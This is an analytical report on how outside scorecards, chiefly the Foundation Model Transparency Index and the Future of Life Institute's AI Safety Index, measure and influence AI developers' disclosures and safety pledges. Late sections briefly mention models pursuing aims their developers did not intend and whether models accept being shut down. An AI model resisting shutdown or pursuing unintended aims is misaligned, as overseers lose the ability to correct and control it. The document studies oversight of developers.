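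The Commission has begun to examine platforms' conduct as well as their reports. *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), by the law firm RPC, describes preliminary findings on whether users can easily report illegal content and contest a platform's decisions. A regulator can investigate whether a company's appeals process works and order the company to fix it, whereas EFF could only read the appeals policy and award or withhold a star.

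## 2023 onwards: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

When OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 in 2023, it deliberately left out the model's size and any details of the hardware and data used for training. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reports that Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, cited OpenAI as an example of how the industry was becoming less transparent. He and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and Princeton had built the index to measure transparency among developers of foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many uses, such as those behind chatbots. Developers disclosed more than 200 previously unpublished pieces of information for the second edition, but by the third some were disclosing less again.

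### One hundred yes-or-no questions

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) defines the first edition's 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-two cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and the labour used to prepare the data. Another 33 cover the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and test results. The last 35 cover how the company distributes the model and what people do with it. The team scores each company on one flagship model.

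In 2024, a company could earn one of the easier points by saying who owned the hardware used to train its model. It had to state this explicitly, even if it thought the answer was obvious, so that anyone could repeat the scoring without guessing. Two researchers separately gave each company a one or a zero and discussed any disagreement. Across all indicators that year, they disagreed on 206 of 1,400 decisions. The team then sent each company its draft scores, and a company with a zero could argue that it had already answered the question, or answer it then. On a similar indicator in 2025, nine of 13 companies named their computing provider. OpenAI had named Microsoft's Azure service in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025, so it did not get the point.

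The researchers have communicated more with companies in each edition. In 2023 they searched for public information and gave companies two weeks to respond. All ten responded, and eight contested some of their scores. In 2024 the companies reported on all 100 indicators and discussed their reports with the researchers for several weeks by email and video call. The researchers published the final reports with the companies' approval. Unlike in the Ranking Digital Rights index, a company could earn points with text it had written for the scorers.

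In 2025 this exchange raised the average score by almost ten points and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 19. Some of the gain came from companies explaining what they had already disclosed rather than disclosing anything new.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Developers that wrote their own report | None | 14 | 7 |
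| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | Meta, 54 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, for a joint model, 85 | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest score | Amazon, 12 | Adept, 33 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |
| Among the weakest categories (share of points earned) | Impact on society, 11%; data labour, 17%; computing power, 17% | Access to training data, 7%; impact on society, 15%; trustworthiness, 29% | Properties of training data, 15%; usage data, 25%; computing power, 26% |

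The index's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists no edition after December 2025. Developers have been least open about their training data and how people use their models. In 2025, none gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Nor did any adequately disclose how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to show what the model could do. This overlap matters because a model may do well on a test if the questions were in its training data.

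### New information in the 2024 reports

For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 companies for reports and received 14. Cohere and Inflection, which the team had scored in 2023, declined to take part. The team also received no report from 01.AI, Databricks or xAI.

The 14 reports led to 233 disclosures of information that had not been public when the process began. On average, each developer disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators but gained only 14.2 points, because some of the information was too incomplete to earn a point. Without these disclosures, the average score would have been about 44 instead of 58, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise since 2023.

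The other seven points could have several causes. The list of companies had changed, several had newer models, and the researchers may have missed some public information in 2023. Such misses seem to be common. In 2025 the team had an AI agent search for information on six companies, and it found relevant material that the researchers had overlooked for an average of 13 indicators per company.

AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer got about half of their points from newly disclosed information. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model for 74 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Aleph Alpha, a German company, revealed that everyone who prepared its training data was an employee working in Germany. AI21 Labs published its first model card, a document that describes a model, for Jurassic-2. The company's score rose from 25 to 75 in seven months, although the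 team rated the same model on the same indicators both times. OpenAI, also rated on the same model as before, gained one point.

This is more direct evidence of influence than EFF or Ranking Digital Rights could usually offer, because the companies made the disclosures in response to the scorers' questions. Other pressures may still explain why companies agreed to answer. Some told the team they were taking part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. The White House and the G7 had also drawn up voluntary codes under which developers would publish transparency reports. But neither customers nor the codes required a company to answer these 100 questions that spring.

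Bommasani's Stanford-led team also looked for signs that a company's earlier score had mattered, by comparing the eight developers it had rated in 2023 with the six it was rating for the first time. The idea came from research on face recognition, where an audit had found that three companies' systems performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later those systems had much smaller gaps, while two systems that the first audit had not covered still had large ones. In the transparency index, the six new developers averaged 57.5, only about a point lower than the other eight.

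The index may still have had an effect, because the newcomers had also written reports and discussed their draft scores. The result suggests that asking developers for a report and letting them improve a draft score had more effect than the previous year's published scores. The comparison is rough because it covers only 14 developers and the two groups differed in other ways. Three of the six newcomers published their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which allow others to run it), compared with three of the other eight, and developers that do so tend to score higher.

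Many of the 233 disclosures were easy for companies to make. The average score for data labour rose from 17 to 50 per cent, largely because three developers said they used no outside workers. The other 11 averaged 36 per cent. The team also usually rounded up when it thought an answer deserved half a point, and gave companies points for saying explicitly that they did not share certain information. Scores fell only for access to training data, from 20 to seven per cent, and disclosure in that category could expose a company to lawsuits.

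### Why the 2025 average was lower

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition of the index. The average score had fallen by 17 points, but only nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. The table shows their scores, including 2023 scores where they exist.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
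| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 (wrote no report) |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 (wrote no report) |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| *Average of all nine* | | *55* | *49* |

These nine companies lost six points on average. The other 11 points of the decline came from changes to the list. Five developers that had averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped out, and the four that replaced them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

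Even the six-point drop partly reflects a change in which companies wrote a report. The seven companies that wrote one in both years averaged 56 in 2024 and 54 in 2025. Some of their individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

Writing a report helps because a company can reveal things that outsiders could not find. But the companies that wrote reports were probably more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something public, such as whether anyone can download the model's weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5.

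Harder indicators also lowered scores. Of the 100 indicators, the team kept only nine unchanged, adapted 36 from earlier ones and wrote 55 new ones. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing in general terms several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A few rules became easier. A company could now name its five largest sources of data instead of all of them, and if another firm held the required information, the company could earn the point by saying so and naming that firm.

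Some companies disclosed less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. Meta had said it trained Llama 2 on 16,000 Nvidia chips, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and not the number. It also published no technical report for Llama 4 and no longer described which kinds of model behaviour it restricted. OpenAI had explained how it enforced its usage policies for GPT-4 but said much less about this for its newer o3 model.

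In most of these cases, the company left out information about a new model that it had given about an old one, rather than deleting anything. For readers who want to understand the current model, the effect is much the same. Mistral, one of the team's examples, changed how it released its main product as well as what it said about it. It had published the weights of the model it chose in 2024 but not those of the model scored in 2025. Wan and colleagues give examples of withdrawn information but no total, so readers cannot tell from their paper how much of the six-point drop came from withdrawal and how much from harder questions.

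The third edition also led to some new disclosures. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models' weights from theft, and the team says some did so because of the index. According to earlier research, 16 companies had promised the White House that they would take such precautions, but 11 had published nothing about them by the end of 2024. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although they had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

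Of the companies the team contacted, 74 per cent agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30 per cent, or seven of 23, did in 2025. Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia and 01.AI declined, and Stability AI and Zhipu AI did not reply. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

Refusing to take part had different consequences for different companies. The team scored six that had written no report, including Anthropic and Mistral, because it considered them too important to leave out. But Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, got no score in 2025. If more companies conclude that they can avoid a score by declining to take part, the index will lose the step that produced most of its new information.

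### Secrecy, customers and the law

Competition gives developers a reason to publish less. In 2025, Anthropic responded to 27 of the 100 indicators by saying the information was proprietary. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason not to disclose their training data, and Anthropic had agreed to settle one for $1.5 billion.

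IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, so full disclosure was possible. But IBM probably had less to protect. It put the total cost of its model at about $10 million. The developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power were the most secretive about how much they used. The index may therefore work best on companies whose secrets are worth least to their rivals.

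Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies wanted to avoid a very low score but had no reason to aim for a high one. If so, the index is not creating the race to the top that EFF had hoped its first chart would start.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, may disclose more because they mainly sell to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into their products. IBM also had a commercial reason to disclose because it advertises its models as trustworthy and contrasts them with models trained on pirated data. But the index influenced the form of what IBM published. The team had given companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed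 the format of these examples.

The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. The team says this did not affect the scoring, and Google's score of 41 suggests that a partnership does not guarantee a high score.

Legal duties explain little of the 2024 and 2025 results. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, after companies had written their reports for both editions, and penalties began a year later. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored 11 points higher on average than non-signatories, but the signatories included both IBM and xAI, whose scores were far apart.

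Any future increase in disclosure will be harder to credit to the index, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The team wrote its 2025 questions on data to match the official template, and Bommasani also helped to write the EU's code of practice. Computing power may need a separate rule. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) argues that companies already track how much computing power they use and should have to publish it.

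### Documentation, safety and business models

A company can score well on the index without having a safe model, because the index rewards candor. OpenAI's only new disclosure in 2024 was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was not accurate enough. Its score rose by one point, even though it had admitted that it lacked a safeguard. A developer can also earn a point for publishing the level of risk at which it would hold back a model, even if outside experts would consider that level too high.

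Equal weights add to the problem. In 2025 OpenAI earned 80 per cent of the points for describing the safeguards it had trained into its model, as many as IBM and more than Writer. It was one of only four companies that evaluated its model's risks before release and published the results at the same time. But its total was only 35, because it disclosed almost nothing about data or computing power. Someone choosing the safest developer would learn little from the totals and more from the separate scores for risks and safeguards. Even those scores measure only what a company has published, not how well its safeguards work.

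Bommasani and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They list several objections, including that transparency is not the same as responsibility, that companies can use it to distract from harder questions, and that companies can game any score. They reply that transparency is "not a panacea" but can help if independent auditors, outside experts and affected communities use the information. This is a fair defence, but it depends on people using the reports, and critics of aid donors found that this was rare in the aid field. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies and their stakeholders should first decide who needs a piece of information and for what decision. By that standard, 100 equally weighted questions for every audience are a poor starting point.

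Companies complained instead that the questions did not suit every kind of business. A firm that sells to other firms may tell its customers a great deal in private and see little reason to tell the public. It may also not know how people use its model, because its customers run the final product. In 2024 several companies asked the team to mark some indicators as not applicable, but the yes-or-no scoring had no such option. The team acknowledged this limitation, and its 2025 rule on information held by another firm partly addresses it.

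In 2025 the four developers that mainly served businesses averaged 68, while the seven that served both businesses and consumers averaged 30. These results do not suggest that the index works against business-focused developers. The new rule may have helped them, since IBM and Writer could point out that their customers held much of the data on how people used their models. But the gap was largest in disclosures about how companies built their models, where the business-focused developers earned about five times as many points as the rest.

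Developers can also influence their scores by choosing which model the team rates. The team asks for the one that best combines cost, ability and effect on society, but it cannot see enough of a company's operations to check the choice. In 2024 Microsoft chose Phi-2, a small model whose weights it had published. A company could raise its score by choosing such a model, without disclosing anything new about the models most of its customers use.

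## 2024 to 2026: grading AI developers on safety

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to grade companies' safeguards, as far as outsiders can see them, whereas a company can earn a point on the Foundation Model Transparency Index by admitting that it lacks a safeguard. Hardin (2024) announced the first edition of the AI Safety Index in *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures* on 11 December 2024, and the fourth came out in July 2026. Between those editions, companies published, or described to the scorers, some of what the institute asked for, but in most cases they had also promised it to a government or faced a law that required it. Meanwhile, the four companies at the top of the latest ranking weakened their pledges to stop development if their models became too dangerous.

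### From documents to a letter grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the latest edition, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of what an indicator covers | Highest grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | The model's results on outside safety tests | B- |
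| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable limits on acceptable risk | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | A plan for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for employees who report safety concerns | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | A published description of how the model should behave | B+ |

The Institute's staff chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, and made sure to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. For each indicator they gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, preferring companies' own documents but also using press reports and test results. They also sent every company a 34-question survey, including 16 questions about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

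Seven outside researchers and governance experts then read the evidence, each grading only their assigned domains. The grades have fixed descriptions. In governance, for example, a B means defined responsibilities with minor gaps, and an F means no credible accountability. Reviewers could decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

The Institute converted the letter grades to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains. The four indicators on existential safety together therefore count as much as the ten on information sharing. Individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot check how any reviewer weighed the evidence.

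### The grades in four editions

The table combines the results in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) with those of the three later editions. Z.ai was formerly called Zhipu AI.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
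| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |
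| *Number of reviewers* | *7* | *6* | *8* | *7* |

No company has scored above a C+ on the AI Safety Index. When the third edition came out on 3 December 2025, Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) reported that none of the leading companies had adequate guardrails against catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The average score of the six companies graded in all four editions rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, but fell to 1.63 in July 2026.

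Letter grades can exaggerate a small change. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. (One passage of that edition still gives the company a C+.) Replacing one reviewer could have lowered the score as much, even if OpenAI had done nothing differently. If four reviewers grade a domain and a newcomer gives OpenAI a D+ where the previous reviewer gave a C, the domain average falls by 0.7 ÷ 4, or 0.175, and the overall score falls by 0.175 ÷ 6, or about 0.03. Two of the eight reviewers left between the third and fourth editions, and one joined.

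Moving an indicator to a different category can have a larger effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) counted companies' lobbying on AI safety laws under governance, and the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) moved it to information sharing.

| Company | Governance, July to December 2025 | Information sharing, July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
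| Anthropic | A- to B- | A- to A- |
| OpenAI | C- to C+ | B to B |
| Google DeepMind | D to C- | B to C |
| Meta | D- to D | D to D- |

Anthropic had supported more AI legislation than its rivals, and the other three had lobbied against some of it. Removing lobbying from the governance grade should therefore have lowered Anthropic's grade and raised the others, and all four changed that way. The same edition also had two new reviewers and several new indicators, so removing lobbying may not fully explain the changes. But Anthropic's governance probably did not worsen that much in five months, especially as the company had just told the Institute more about its whistleblowing policy.

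Reviewers have also given different grades to the same document. xAI's safety framework, dated 20 August 2025, earned a D+ in December and a D the following July. DeepSeek's governance grade fell from D to F over the same months, although the staff had found no published whistleblowing policy to assess and no reports of retaliation. Some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of incidents.

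In July 2026 the Institute added two indicators to current harms, one on safety incidents and one on military use. Several companies had started dropping their bans on military work in 2024, two years before the index had a separate indicator for it. Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-, and reviewers cited its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. The new indicator on incidents may account for part of that fall. A change of a few tenths in an overall score is therefore weak evidence that a company behaved differently, and dated records of particular practices are a better test.

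### Whistleblowing policies

AI developers also faced several outside pressures around the time of the index. In May 2024, seven months before the first edition, AI developers at a summit in Seoul promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025, the same month as the second edition. California enacted SB 53 that September, and the law took effect in January 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, in December 2025, the same month as the third edition.

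In July 2025 OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. The index cannot be credited with this; the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI had acted only after the press reported on its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which limit what people may say about the company. One copy of the policy also has October 2024 in its file name, two months before the first index.

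In the second edition, the Institute recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish their full policies, as OpenAI had. By November, Anthropic had shared more details and promised to release a public version soon. It issued the policy to staff in February 2026, and the published version that the Institute assessed is dated 24 March. The other three had not published full policies by June 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta described theirs in the survey. xAI described its policy in the survey for the third edition but did not answer the survey for the fourth.

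SB 53 and the EU code are possible causes of Anthropic's decision to publish its policy. The California law protects employees who report a catastrophic risk, and requires an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on any investigation. The EU code, which Anthropic signed, mentions posting the policy on a company's website as one way to make it available to workers. But Google DeepMind had also signed the code and kept its policy private, so the law and the code do not fully explain why Anthropic published. Anthropic had told the scorer that it planned to publish, as Tumblr had with its endorsement of the Santa Clara Principles. Anthropic's decision is the most plausible case of the index changing what a company disclosed.

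The published policy covers only breaches of Anthropic's own safety framework. The company told the Future of Life Institute that a broader policy, on violations of law and company rules, remains internal.

### Safety frameworks and survey replies

In December 2024 the AI Safety Index gave Meta, xAI and Zhipu each an F for safety frameworks. By July 2025, Meta and xAI had risen to D+, although xAI had only a draft framework. All three companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which called for a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That deadline is a more likely reason for Meta's and xAI's frameworks than a grade published two months before it.

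Zhipu had the same low mark and had made the same promise. The Future of Life Institute reminded it of the promise in July 2025, but Zhipu still had no public framework in June 2026. Mistral, another signatory, had none either. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework. Every graded company with a framework had therefore promised governments that it would publish one. Neither that promise nor an F was enough to make the remaining signatories publish theirs.

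xAI finished its framework five weeks after the second edition told it to improve the draft. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect earlier that month, and xAI had agreed to the safety chapter of the code, so the index was again not the only pressure. The reviewers gave the finished framework the same D+ as the draft.

The new frameworks of 2026 are more the result of legislation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In addition to its voluntary policy, Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, the same figures California uses to define a catastrophic risk.

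Meta's framework of April 2026 contains a similar clue in its promise of a way for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk. Those words come almost unchanged from SB 53. In "Who Has Your Back", matching language suggested that Facebook had copied a promise that EFF had already rewarded, but here it suggests that Meta was following the statute. Meta's grade for frameworks rose from D+ to C- in July 2026, probably mostly because of the law.

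In its framework, Meta also promises to publish a specification of how it intends its models to behave, including whether they accept being shut down. This promise is harder to attribute to a law. The Future of Life Institute lists no US law that requires such a specification, and although the EU code calls for one, Meta refused to sign the code. The index has an indicator for it, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already published similar documents, so Meta may have been following its competitors rather than trying to raise its grade.

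Laws can also require reports that a company's own policy does not. OpenAI told the Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours.

No law requires companies to answer the survey, so their replies are a direct response to the index. Three of seven companies answered for the July 2025 edition, five of eight for the next (Fortune, 2025), and five of nine for the latest. Meta did not answer in 2025 but did in 2026, after being urged to in the third edition. Alibaba and DeepSeek ignored the same advice.

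Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and that taking part "shows that they care". He may be right, but he is describing companies that his own institute grades, and no company has been quoted in support of his claim. The share of companies taking part also fell slightly between the last two editions. Meta took the easiest of the three steps that the third edition recommended to it. The other two were to sign the EU code and to join international reporting schemes, and by June 2026 Meta had not signed the code or filed a report under the G7's scheme.

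### Weaker promises to pause

A pledge to pause applies when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards than the company has ready. Signatories to the Seoul commitments made such a pledge, agreeing not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

Reviewers for the July 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such pledges. The table shows their findings alongside the companies' grades for safety frameworks.

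| Company | Current framework | What reviewers found | Framework grade, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Replaced a promise to pause alone with a promise to consider it, depending on competitors | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors | C+ to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | In effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions | C+ to C |
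| Meta | April 2026 | Retreated from its pause commitments | D+ to C- |

Anthropic received a higher grade for its framework in the same edition in which a reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers gave the higher grade because they thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed and because it had added an annual outside review of whether the company follows its own procedures. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, so a more thorough document could make up for a weaker promise. A reader who saw only the grades would conclude that Anthropic's framework had improved, and would miss the change that troubled the panel most.

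The new terms are weaker than the old ones, but they still set some limits. OpenAI may relax a safeguard because of a competitor only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors plays a major part.

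Competition helps explain why the index did not prevent the retreat. Poorly rated polluters cut their emissions more when they faced strong competition, but many of those cuts were cheap, whereas an AI company that pauses alone could lose its lead and its customers. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but neither offered to go first. Both required that well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their earlier commitments. If either does so while its competitors have not, that would be much better evidence of the index's influence than a survey reply.

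### Objections to the index

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the Institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 open letter that the Institute organised. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Endorsing it became an indicator in the third edition, less than two months after the letter's release.

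These two indicators can't change a grade much. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on one of them would add 0.4 to the domain score and 0.07 to the overall score. In practice they seem to matter even less. Z.ai answered the latest survey and its chief executive signed the letter, but it got a D for information sharing. So did Alibaba and xAI, which had done neither. Anthropic led the domain with a B+, although only six of its staff, and none of its leaders, had signed the letter.

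The Institute defends the indicator on the letter by arguing that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. That is a reason to want companies to sign, but it does not answer the objection that the index partly measures agreement with the Institute's own policy. The Institute could avoid this problem by reporting endorsements separately from the grades.

The survey has a larger indirect effect because the answers also count as evidence in other parts of the assessment. The staff scored 29 features of each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 and gave zero where they had no information. Google's policy is private, but the company described it in the survey and averaged 5.6, close to Anthropic's 5.7 and above OpenAI's 5.4. A company with an equally good private policy that ignored the survey would have scored near zero. To its credit, the Institute publishes the replies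 in full, so companies that answer the survey also disclose the information to the public.

Mistral objected to the whole approach. It told Axios that publishing its models' weights lets customers build in the safety controls they need, and that the index penalises this. The argument has some force for indicators about controlling access to a model, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. Axios also pointed out that the Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The Institute says it picks reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements.

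The Future of Life Institute largely agrees with the objection that published text is a poor guide to conduct. It says it often cannot distinguish a secretive company from one whose safety work is poor, and it describes companies' stated commitments as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It tries to compensate with test results, news reports and court cases, which sometimes works. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored a respectable 4.7, but reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The reviewers could take this into account only because the dispute had become public. They had no such evidence on how well companies protect their models from theft, which the Institute does not try to grade.

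### Other graders

SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, rates only safety frameworks. It asks how a company identifies risks, how it sets limits on them, what safeguards it uses and who is responsible. It looks for limits written as pairs of measurable conditions. For example, if a model passes a certain test of its ability to help make a biological weapon, a safeguard of a certain strength must already be in place. The AI Safety Index takes its four framework indicators from SaferAI and uses some of its evidence, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation, even though the index's reviewers set their own grades. Their influence on companies is also hard to separate, because a company that rewrites its framework to improve its rating from one will probably do better with both.

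Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch evaluated in technical detail what companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks, and a companion site examined their claims about model safety. He last updated both in September 2025. The Institute had relied on his list of safety research and had to add later papers itself. The method needs repeated comparisons, which a scorecard that depends on one person cannot offer. Ranking Digital Rights faced the same problem despite having a much larger staff.

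Tracking the Seoul commitments is simpler, since anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but it is harder to check whether the company follows it. The index records that Anthropic and Meta have substantially implemented their frameworks and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still doing so, but this information comes largely from the companies. Similarly, researchers who checked companies' promises to the White House could see who had published something about protecting models' weights, but not how good the protection was.

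### Outside audits

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined one company using more than public documents. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

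Of the five companies' published frameworks, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's provide for any outside audit. Anthropic's annual review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. OpenAI's audits cover the security controls for its more capable models.

Illinois's SB 315 may lead to wider audits. It requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check that it complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own published framework. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it.

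In July 2026, the index recommended that Google DeepMind and Meta introduce audits. If either company now does so, the Illinois law will be a more obvious reason than its grade.

The value of these audits will depend on who pays for them and what the auditors examine. The index's reviewers thought outside testing was less independent when the developer paid for it, and the companies will hire their own auditors. Anthropic's own annual review is meant to check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
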